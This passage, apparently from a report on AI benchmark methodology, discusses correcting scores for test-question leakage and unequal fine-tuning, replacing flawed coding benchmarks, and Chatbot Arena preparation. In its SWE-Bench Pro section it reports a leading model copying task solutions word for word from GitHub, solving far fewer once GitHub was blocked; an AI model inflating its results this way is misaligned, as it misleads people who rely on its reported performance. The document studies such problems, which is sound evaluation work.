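They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the benchmarks agreed on about 88 per cent of model pairs, up from 76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Showing each model five solved examples in the prompt, a much lighter form of preparation, raised the average only to 0.61.

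Fine-tuning itself might have created this agreement, so Zhang and colleagues also ranked the original models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had come out. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, which suggests that the fine-tuned scores reflect something the base models already had. The average was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, whose tuning makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

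However, much of the agreement comes from the difference between large and small models. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about more than a third of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within a size group, because models differ mainly in compute. But people often choose among models of similar size, and equal practice helps them much less than the overall figure suggests.

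### Limits of equal fine-tuning

Evaluators can fine-tune a model only if they have its weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and some commercial developers make this difficult. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers, perhaps fairly, but evaluators still can't correct the comparison. Many newer benchmarks also come without training questions. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computing time. In the original study, it took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, compared with about 400 for the tests.

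The newest of the 56 models date from mid-2024, and the follow-up used no model larger than 14 billion parameters. The correction also worked on 36 chat models from the earlier period, but neither study tried it on agents that spend hours on a programming task. Practice material for such tasks would cost far more to produce than multiple-choice questions.

The correction also works only if the practice closely matches the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, practice reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. The practice questions mostly had four options, so models had little practice in choosing letters beyond D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut each question to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. A lead that remains after the correction could therefore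 come from real ability or from earlier practice that the correction failed to match.

The correction may erase real differences in skill. A developer that adds mathematics problems to pretraining may produce a model that reasons better. If an evaluator then fine-tunes an older model on 600,000 mathematics problems, the older model may learn the same skill and score similarly. This is the intended result if practice counts as exposure gain, but it would be wrong to conclude that the original models are equally good at mathematics.

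This matters less for MMLU, where the change of format showed that newer models had mostly learned to answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers had no similar way to separate format from skill on GSM8K, so more of the 19-point GSM8K lead could be useful learning. The GSM8K estimate is also less precise. A separate analysis put the lead that practice couldn't account for at zero, but with a standard error of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a real lead of about 6 points.

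Equal practice also does little to correct for leaked questions. A model that has memorised part of a test keeps its advantage over one that hasn't, except for whatever it forgets during fine-tuning.

### Taking away credit for leaked questions

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues take credit away instead. Their Anti-Hack score marks every recited question as wrong and keeps the total number of questions the same. If a model recites a share L of the test,

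reported score = L × accuracy on recited questions + (1 − L) × accuracy on the rest

Anti-Hack score = (1 − L) × accuracy on the rest

Giving no credit for recited problems cut ERNIE-5.5-Flash's GSM8K score from 1,203 correct answers out of 1,319 to 227, out of the roughly 263 problems it hadn't recited. These results are consistent with very different levels of ability, depending on how many of the recited problems one assumes the model could have solved without having seen them.

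| If ERNIE had never seen the problems it recited, it would have | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| failed all of them | 17.2% |
| done as well on them as on the rest | about 86% |
| solved all the ones it solves now | 91.2% |

The true figure is very likely well above the lower bound of 17 per cent. A model that solves 86 per cent of the unrecited problems would be very unlikely to fail all the recited ones without having seen them. ERNIE also scored 74.6 per cent on the much harder competition problems in MATH-500, none of which it recited with their answers. However, 17 per cent is a lower bound only if the model's exposure didn't help it solve the unrecited problems.

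The 86 per cent figure is an imperfect estimate, mainly because ERNIE may remember answers to problems that it didn't recite word for word, which would make the figure too high. It could also be too low. Long problems are harder to recite exactly and may be harder to solve; if so, the unrecited problems would understate the model's ability on the whole test. With only 263 problems, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. The figure also includes any benefit from practising similar problems.

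### Whether the ranking really reverses

ERNIE's fall from first to last among the four base models needs the same scrutiny. The last column of this table gives the approximate averages over 20 benchmarks if an evaluator drops the recited questions instead of marking them wrong. They come from dividing each Anti-Hack score by the share of questions the model didn't recite, then averaging the results.

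| Base model | Reported average | Recited questions marked wrong | Recited questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | about 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | about 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | about 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | about 78 |

ERNIE stays first when the recited questions are left out. The reversal therefore depends on treating every recited question as one the model couldn't have answered.

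This doesn't show that ERNIE is the best of the four, or where it ranks among them. Hidden exposure to the remaining questions could easily account for its lead of about 4 points, since a few copies of each question produced much larger gains in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues.

Anti-Hack scores also depend heavily on how strictly recitation is defined. For the same ERNIE answers on HumanEval+, the score falls from 84.8 to 78.7 if a match must include the benchmark's own solution, but to 1.2 if the question alone is enough.

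Qin and colleagues don't regard WinoGrande's twin-sentence matches as leaks, but they still penalise them when calculating the averages. As a result, all four models lose at least 9 points on WinoGrande, and these matches account for about a third of the 1.5-point drop in DeepSeek's average score.

The Anti-Hack score is most useful for checking how much a model's results depend on detected leaks. DeepSeek and Hy3 lose so little that such leaks can't explain much of their results. ERNIE's drop shows how much of its reported average comes from questions it had seen, which is a good reason to distrust the average but doesn't provide a replacement.

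### Dropping leaked questions

Dropping the questions a model could recite can change a comparison a lot or hardly at all. On GSM8K, ERNIE remains slightly ahead of the other three models. On GPQA, it reportedly scored 59 per cent, about 8 points above the next-best models, but that lead disappears without the recited questions. It got about 76 per cent of those right but only 50 per cent of the others, level with DeepSeek and MiMo.

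Dropping the recited problems from HumanEval leaves only six of the 164 problems for ERNIE. It solved all six, but that is too few for a useful comparison.

Chai and colleagues also object that removing questions changes the benchmark, so the new score is no longer comparable with earlier ones, and that any leaked questions the detector misses will still inflate the score. Suppose a model would get 60 per cent of questions right without having seen them in training, but gets 95 per cent of leaked ones right. Suppose also that a detector catches 80 per cent of the leaked questions and removes no clean ones.

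| Share of test leaked | Score before correction | Score after dropping detected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.5% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 65.8% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 82.5% |

The correction works well when few questions have leaked. When most have leaked, the leaked questions that the correction missed make up much of the remaining questions, so the corrected score is still 22 points too high.

Evaluators also need to score every model on the same remaining questions. If they drop different questions for each model, as in the last column of the ranking table, one model may get an easier test. They can avoid this by removing every question that at least one model recited, although that shortens the test further.

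### Suppressing recall at run time

Chai and colleagues keep all the questions and try to stop the model from using what it has memorised. Their method, DeconIEP, leaves the wording of a question alone but slightly changes the embeddings, the numbers that represent the question inside the model. A small additional network chooses the changes. The researchers train it to make the exposed model's answers resemble those of a reference model with less exposure, usually the version from before fine-tuning. In simplified form, it minimises

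KL(exposed model's answers after the change ‖ reference model's answers)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the main experiments, no number in the embeddings could change by more than 0.001.

The researchers tested this on their deliberately contaminated models. Each one's clean twin shows what the corrected score should have been.

| Model and benchmark | Clean twin | Exposed model | After correction |
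|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0 | 90.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6 | 92.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 98.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5 | 97.6 | 62.0 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 97.6 | 53.3 |

The corrected scores are much closer to the clean ones, but the remaining inflation ranges from less than 1 point to almost 25. An evaluator without a clean twin wouldn't know how much inflation remained.

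Stronger suppression also lowers scores that leakage didn't inflate. DeconIEP lowered scores by 1 to 4 points on a benchmark that hadn't leaked. Allowing it to make changes ten times as large cut the remaining inflation for Llama 3 on MMLU from 16.5 points to 3.2, but raised the loss on the unleaked benchmark from 4.1 points to 10.2. Other methods left too much inflation in place or lowered scores too far. Rewording each question with another language model hardly affected unleaked scores, but it also left Mistral's score on the leaked TruthfulQA questions at 97.6. A method that edits the parts of the network thought to store shortcuts lowered Qwen2.5's score on the leaked MMLU questions to 41.6, which is 25 points below its uncontaminated counterpart.

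A deeper problem is that DeconIEP trains the exposed model to imitate the reference. In these experiments, the clean twins had gained little over the reference, so imitation brought scores close to the correct values. If fine-tuning had also improved the model's real skills, imitating the reference could suppress those gains too. The tests for damage used a different benchmark from the leaked one, so they wouldn't reveal this.

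Such a correction would be difficult to apply to Soofi S. Its developers have a saved version from before the GPQA questions entered training, which could serve as a reference, but the model also learned a great deal else during the same phase. Moving its GPQA-Diamond score back towards the earlier level might remove the effect of the leak or gains from useful training, and readers couldn't tell which from the corrected score.

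### When each correction fits

Equal fine-tuning suits a team choosing an open model to adapt for its own task. The team will fine-tune the model anyway, so it cares more about performance after fine-tuning than before. The same correction suits researchers testing whether a new pretraining method uses compute better. It doesn't suit a customer who will use a finished model unchanged, because the customer benefits from whatever practice the developer has already given the model.

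How well a score can be corrected for leaked questions depends mostly on the share that leaked. When the share is small, evaluators can calculate the score twice, once counting the leaked questions as wrong and once dropping them, and report the two results as a range. For DeepSeek that range is about 76.5 to 78, which is narrow enough to be useful. ERNIE's range on GSM8K is 17 to 86, and no choice of formula will narrow it, so evaluators need new questions.

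Researchers can suppress recall if they have a model's weights and an earlier version without the leak, and if little else changed between the two. This is hard to apply to ERNIE, whose base model was already exposed, unless its developer has a cleaner version from earlier in pretraining.

When models differ in both their training on similar tasks and their exposure to leaked test questions, an evaluator can apply both corrections by fine-tuning all the models on the same material and then scoring them on questions that none of them recited. This doesn't correct for undetected leaks, and it requires access to every model in the comparison.

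## Replacing a benchmark without losing the comparison

When too much of a benchmark has leaked for any correction to work, as with ERNIE and GSM8K, evaluators need a new test. Its scores can't be compared with the old ones until somebody works out how the two tests relate. Coding benchmarks have gone through several replacements since 2024, with enough published detail to see what went wrong.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

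The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and took its tasks from 12 public Python projects. Some task descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

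OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the task description. In one task, the tests imported a function named get_annotation, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another, the tests checked for fixes to three bugs, although the description covered only one.

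The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that OpenAI had picked because a model found them hard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, less than 3 points above the record. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible, which account for about 6 points of its score. Since OpenAI's probe had found models reproducing some of the solutions from memory, part of the late progress could well have been exposure gain.

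OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The announcement did not include a way to convert scores between the two tests.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent over eight months that began before this recommendation. OpenAI audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27 per cent of the benchmark), and engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34 per cent). One task description asked for a single space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests expected two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

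OpenAI had a reason to dislike SWE-Bench Pro. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on it in one index and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But Scale AI's own researchers also found many faults in the benchmark. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs dealt with the grading software or the test environment, so these figures don't mean that two thirds of the tasks were unfair.

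### What raised the scores

Faulty tests can't explain a 57-point rise, because the same faults were there from the start, but they do make the final score hard to interpret. The engineers thought that weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Most of the other broken tasks, about 25 per cent of the benchmark, could easily fail a correct solution. If they always did, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 75 per cent, but the top score was 80.3. Either some of those tasks were fairer than the engineers thought, or models were meeting unstated requirements. A model could do that by guessing from nearby code, remembering the original fix, or looking it up.

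Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks are worth almost 16 points, although some of the loss may be ordinary variation between runs. Those points inflate the score but are not exposure gain.

Better agent software, which gives a model its tools and runs its commands, can also raise scores. The Center for AI Safety ran the same models with two sets of software in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3 per cent with a plain command line and 50.7 per cent with Codex, and OpenAI had reported 54.4 per cent. If the early and late record scores came from different software, several points of the rise may be due to the software rather than the models.

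The share that came from training exposure is harder to estimate. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of exposure than on SWE-bench Verified, but the fixes were public throughout.

Even so, much of the rise is probably real progress. With network access closed, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the repaired tasks, so leading models no longer need to look up answers, though they may still remember some. The altered DeepSWE tasks provide better evidence, because they have no published solutions to remember and Kimi-K3.1-Pro still solved 68 per cent of them. These results don't show how much of the rise each cause explains. Measuring that would require testing early and late models under the same conditions, including some models that had never seen the fixes.

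### Repairing a benchmark

The least disruptive option is to keep the test and fix it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark's 89 command-line tasks had already been through human review and attempts to cheat them, but 28 still needed repair. A task could have more than one fault. In 57 per cent of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 43 per cent, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In 29 per cent, the computer or the time limit was too small for a correct solution to run reliably.

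Changes outside the benchmark can make a baseline unreliable, because they can cause the same model to score lower on the same test than it did a year earlier.

AI agents did the first round of checking. Their reported accuracy implies that they flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 eventually repaired, so people had to review the flags. Even this overlap overstates the agents' accuracy, because their reports helped decide which tasks to repair.

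Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions, which is what makes the repair useful as a model for others. The best-fitting line was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60 per cent on the old version should therefore score about 64.5 per cent on the new one. The conference abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re reports that the largest rise was 12 points. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. But the line predicts individual agents' scores poorly. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above it, while the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version than on the old one. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them mainly helped agents that could solve hard tasks.

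Repairing a benchmark doesn't reduce exposure, because most of the tasks and their solutions stay the same. It also doesn't restore headroom for the strongest systems. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 fails about four of the 642 remaining tasks, and its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is well within the margin of error. Dan and colleagues also report results on a hard subset, where 11 systems score from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. The subset has only 51 tasks, so each is worth about 2 percentage points.

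### Private tests

Keeping tasks secret prevents them from entering training data directly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 newly written coding tasks, keeps 76 private and checks its tasks for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. If the split had been random, how much better a model does on the 24 public tasks than on the private ones would give a very rough estimate of its gain from leaks. For a model that solves half the tasks, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of nearly 12 percentage points.

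Secrecy also has a cost. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested whether private benchmarks last longer. They studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its expected error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

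saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and near 0 when it could not. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. However, only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from privacy. The study measured whether benchmarks still separate the best models, not exposure gain, and even a perfectly secret test will saturate if models learn to do the tasks.

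Older benchmarks were more often saturated: 55 per cent of those over five years old were, compared with 43 per cent of those up to two years old, although the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula. If the top score is 93 per cent and the fifth is 90, the study's default settings give a saturation index of 0.88 for a test of 500 questions and 0.56 for one of 10,000. Larger tests separate close scores better, but they don't necessarily leave more for models to learn.

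Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. They also point out that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task.

### Newly written tasks

DeepSWE goes further than repairing a benchmark or keeping it secret. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 active public projects in five programming languages. Agents work without internet access, and hand-written tests check what the program does, regardless of the names or structure the solution uses. Datacurve, which made the benchmark, says the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

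Datacurve also compared the benchmarks' grading. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24 per cent of correct solutions and accepted 8.5 per cent of wrong ones, while DeepSWE rejected 1.1 per cent of correct solutions and accepted 0.3 per cent of wrong ones.

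Errors on that scale hide differences between models. If p is the share of tasks a model really solves, its score on SWE-Bench Pro would be

score = 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p)

Two models that really solve 80 and 60 per cent of tasks would score 62.5 and 49 on SWE-Bench Pro, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 13.5. On DeepSWE the gap would stay close to 20. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, using a small sample and an AI judge, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Two other groups have since confirmed that SWE-Bench Pro had serious faults.

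New benchmark tasks can also end up in training data. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* explains that the files anyone can download to run the benchmark include the reference solutions. The benchmark software hides these solutions from the agent during a test, but that doesn't keep them out of the next model's training data. The drops in scores on altered DeepSWE tasks are hard to interpret without a model that hasn't been exposed to the originals, but they are already a reason to watch for this.

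### Tests renewed by date

Some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench for programming, keep adding questions published after the models' training data ends. This helps keep test questions out of the training data, but one month's questions may be harder than another's. A model's score could then fall because it no longer benefits from leaked questions, or only because the new batch is harder. To distinguish these causes, evaluators have to rerun some of the same models on each new batch.

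Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, do without questions altogether. They collect newly published news, fiction, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, and measure how well base models predict the text. Better predictions allow a computer to store the text in fewer bits, so the score is a compression rate:

compression rate = 100 × bits needed / (8 × bytes in the original)

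A 1,000-byte article takes up 8,000 bits. If a model's predictions would compress it to 480 bits, the compression rate is 6 per cent, and lower is better. On 7,000 samples from July 2026, Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.00 per cent and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base 6.24. The test has no answers to leak and no exam format to practise. A new article may still quote an old one, and Tan and colleagues accept that recency doesn't prove a test is clean. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities. How well a base model predicts the news is also weak evidence of whether an agent built on it can repair software.

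In another kind of renewal, people look for questions that the current model gets wrong, developers train the next model on them, and the cycle repeats. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analysed this mathematically. If each round of training can get the error on its current data down to ε, and the starting data are representative enough, a majority vote of the models from the first three rounds has an error of roughly ε². With ε at 5 per cent, that is about 0.25 per cent, ignoring constants.

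After that, further rounds aren't guaranteed to help, because a new model can fail on cases that earlier ones got right. The process also collects any mislabelled examples, since a correct model appears to fail on them. Running several of these cycles and combining the results reduces the error to roughly ε³, but this is harder to organise. The negative result describes a worst case, so progress needn't stall on every task, but it did stall in simulations. The theorem doesn't apply to tests renewed only by date, which are a different design.

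### Practising for Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day from its users, who see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula much like Rasch's turns the votes into scores. There is no fixed test to leak, so one might expect exposure to matter little.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests and found that developers could still prepare for them. Of the prompts in a sample from December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January, or 9 per cent counting close paraphrases. Developers also see the prompts sent to their own models. The paper estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent.

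To measure how much training on Arena data helps, researchers fine-tuned three copies of a model, each with a different share of Arena data. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts on which an AI judges the responses, and also tested them on MMLU.

| Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
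| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score didn't improve, as one would expect from practice for a particular kind of test. But MMLU measures knowledge, so a real improvement in answering everyday questions might not raise the MMLU score.

Developers could also test several versions privately and release one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are equally good, because scores vary by chance. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them.

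LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test privately and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It pointed out that ArenaHard is a separate benchmark from the Arena, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. By its calculation, picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 new votes.

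The operators have a stake in the leaderboard, and so do several of the critics, who worked at Cohere, which competes on it. The operators are right that ArenaHard can't show the size of the effect on the Arena itself, and that new votes tend to lower a score that was high by luck. With a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, and fresh votes would correct this. But they would not remove the benefit of choosing the version that suits Arena users best, or of training on their prompts. LMArena regards this benefit as good because it helps people find models they like. It is good for those users, but it is exposure gain for anyone who reads the score as a measure of general ability.

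Renewing the prompts also changes what the score measures. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80 per cent to nearly half between April 2023 and January 2025. The operators had also stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it. A model removed early keeps a score based on a different mix of prompts. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one of four models halfway through such a shift changed the ranking of the others.

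### Handing over to a new test

Whichever replacement evaluators choose, they need to run the same models on both benchmarks for a period. They should start before the old benchmark saturates, because scores of 99.1 and 99.4 per cent give almost no information about how two models differ.

Everything except the benchmark has to stay the same, including the agent software, network access and time limits. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one choice of agent software than with another, and the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time. An evaluator who changed the time limit along with the benchmark would have mistaken the effect of the extra time for a difference in difficulty.

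The models should cover a wide range of ability, and some must not have been exposed to the old test. In this invented example, the two tests are equally hard, and no model has been exposed to the new one.

| Model | Exposed to old test | Old score | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| B | Yes | 77 | 65 | 12 |
| C | Yes | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| D | No | 58 | 58 | 0 |
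| E | No | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An evaluator who ran only A, B and C would conclude that the new test is 12 points harder. To continue the old series, the evaluator would add 12 points to every new score, so a later model's 75 would be recorded as 87. If the series began with E's 50, progress would appear to be 37 points when it was actually 25. A pass mark of 80 on the old test would become 68 on the new one, and model A would pass with an ability of 70.

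The average of A, B and C converts correctly from 77 to 65 because the same three exposed models took both tests. The mistake is applying their 12-point difference to anything else.

Adding D and E doesn't help if the evaluator fits one line to all five models. The unexposed models are also the weakest, so the line mixes the effect of exposure into the relation between the tests. It passes within 6 points of every model and so seems to fit well, but it converts a new score of 75 to about 92, which is worse than before. Comparing C and D is useful because they are almost equal on the new test and 14 points apart on the old one. Evaluators therefore need at least one unexposed model about as able as the exposed ones. Such models are rare, as the search for a MaxxBench control showed. If the old test has a private part of the same difficulty, the evaluator can use it to link the two tests, since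 even exposed models shouldn't have seen its questions.

The next step is to check how far individual models fall from the line. On Terminal-Bench, one agent was 7 points off, even though 61 of the 89 tasks had needed no repair. Two tests with no tasks in common will usually agree less well, so a converted score needs a wide margin of error. To find which tasks cause the gaps, evaluators also need results for each task, not just totals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page has per-task results for 68 systems.

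Finally, evaluators should disclose the break in the series. When the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026, The Decoder reported that Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Someone who saw only a chart of the index would think that Codex had improved. Evaluators can prevent this by leaving a dated gap in the line and publishing both scores for every model that took both tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, also calls for leaderboards to publish their audits and leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other embodied systems, adds that maintainers should keep snapshots of old versions. An evaluator who later finds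 a model that wasn't exposed to the old test can then run it on the snapshot and correct the link between old and new scores.

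## Deciding which claims a score can support

Even after evaluators have linked a new benchmark to an old one, the scores usually still include some unknown exposure gain, G. How much this matters depends on the claim, because each kind of claim requires a different condition on G in the identity S = C + G + noise.

| Claim | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Level | It solves 80 per cent of such tasks | G is near zero, and the test tasks resemble the ones people care about |
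| Rank | It is better than model B | Any difference in G is too small to reverse the difference in C |
| Trend | It gained 10 points in a year | G is the same at the start and the end |
| Threshold | It is below the danger line | G and noise are too small to move the score across the line |

### Levels and ranks on ImageNet

The best evidence that model rankings stay reliable longer than the scores themselves comes from ImageNet, a test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet in 2012 and transformed the field. Researchers then spent years tuning models against the same test images, which could have inflated later scores.

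Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and period as the originals and gave paid workers the original instructions for choosing them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The order of the models barely changed, and their scores lay close to a line:

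new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Two models 10 points apart on the old test were about 11 points apart on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the later and better models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They couldn't rule out that exposure to the old test had raised every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged but make every old score too high.

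The researchers also found that small choices in building a test can greatly change the level of scores. Each image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who thought it belonged in its class. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed incorrect images from each.

| Average selection frequency | Average change from the original score |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
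| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

"This model classifies 83 per cent of images correctly" is a claim about one particular set of images, even if the model was never trained on them. The score is also uncertain because some images have more than one plausible label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that this is true of about 20 per cent of ImageNet's images.

A simple model by Recht and colleagues, which they offer only as an illustration, shows how ranks can survive such changes. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

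accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a percentile. With σ at 1, classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86 and 76 per cent when μ is 0. If the images get harder and μ rises to 0.5, they score 76 and 64. Both levels fall, but the better classifier stays ahead.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but has different classes. Software picked the images from the web by their captions, without human labelling. They trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on it, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

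The nine designs were major steps in a decade of progress, so they are easier to rank than nine close competitors would be. Kornblith and colleagues, who also retrained their models, had earlier found that rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller and older datasets. Still, Hardt has good reason to call rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks" in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

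### Why ranks are less stable for language models

One of Hardt's two reasons why this stability doesn't carry over to language models is that nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on. ImageNot compared model designs after training each one on the same data, whereas someone choosing a language model compares finished models that were trained differently. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending their result to the use of scores as measures of a model's capabilities.

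Unequal exposure to test data can reverse a ranking. Suppose the weaker classifier had trained on the old test images, raising its effective skill on them from 1.0 to 1.6. Under the skill formula, it would take the lead on the old test with 87 per cent but still score 64 per cent on the new one, 12 points behind the stronger classifier.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash came first or last of four language models depending on how evaluators treated the questions it recited. Unequal practice also affects rankings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked quite differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, until the researchers prepared every model for the task with reinforcement learning. Their method needs no separate practice questions, which removes one obstacle to equal preparation.

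Hardt's other reason is that language-model benchmarks pool many tasks into one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks rank models by how often each beats another on a task. In the paper's example, three models are tested on nine tasks, and then a fourth model is added.

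| Number of tasks | Order of A, B and C | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. Adding D puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16, though neither has changed, because D beats A on three tasks and never beats B. This is a case of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, which implies that no rule based only on rankings can always ignore irrelevant candidates while also respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one voter decide everything.

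When scores are averaged, errors in one test's answer key can change which model ranks first. Suppose A scores 80 and 60 on two tests, and B scores 70 and 72, so B leads by 71 to 70. If someone replaces half the answers in the second test's key with random ones, the gap on that test shrinks from 12 points to 6, and A takes the lead even though neither model's ability has changed.

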